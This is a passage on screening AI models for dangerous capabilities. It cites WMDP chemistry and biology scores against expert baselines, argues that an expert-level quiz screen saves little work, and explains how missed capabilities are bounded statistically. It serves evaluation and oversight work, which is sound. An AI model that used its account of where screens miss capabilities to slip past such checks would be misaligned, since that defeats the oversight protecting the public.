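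The problem with high scores is that nearly every recent model gets them. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* compares models with experts on WMDP, a multiple-choice test meant as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The best model scores 80.9% in chemistry, where the expert baseline is 43.3%, and 87.5% in biology, where it is 60.5%. The paper attributes the models' lead on such tests mainly to recall across a whole field, not to an ability to do science. On its scientific knowledge axis, every model since 2023 is above the human baselines. A screen set at expert level would be cautious, but it would send nearly all of these models on to the expensive tests and so save almost no work.

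An evaluator can check how well a quiz works as a screen by giving the full test to some models that failed the quiz. A single success would show that the quiz can miss a dangerous capability. A run of failures is weaker evidence that the quiz is reliable, because even if none of 20 randomly chosen models succeeded, as many as 14% of the models that fail the quiz might still be able to succeed under the same elicitation.
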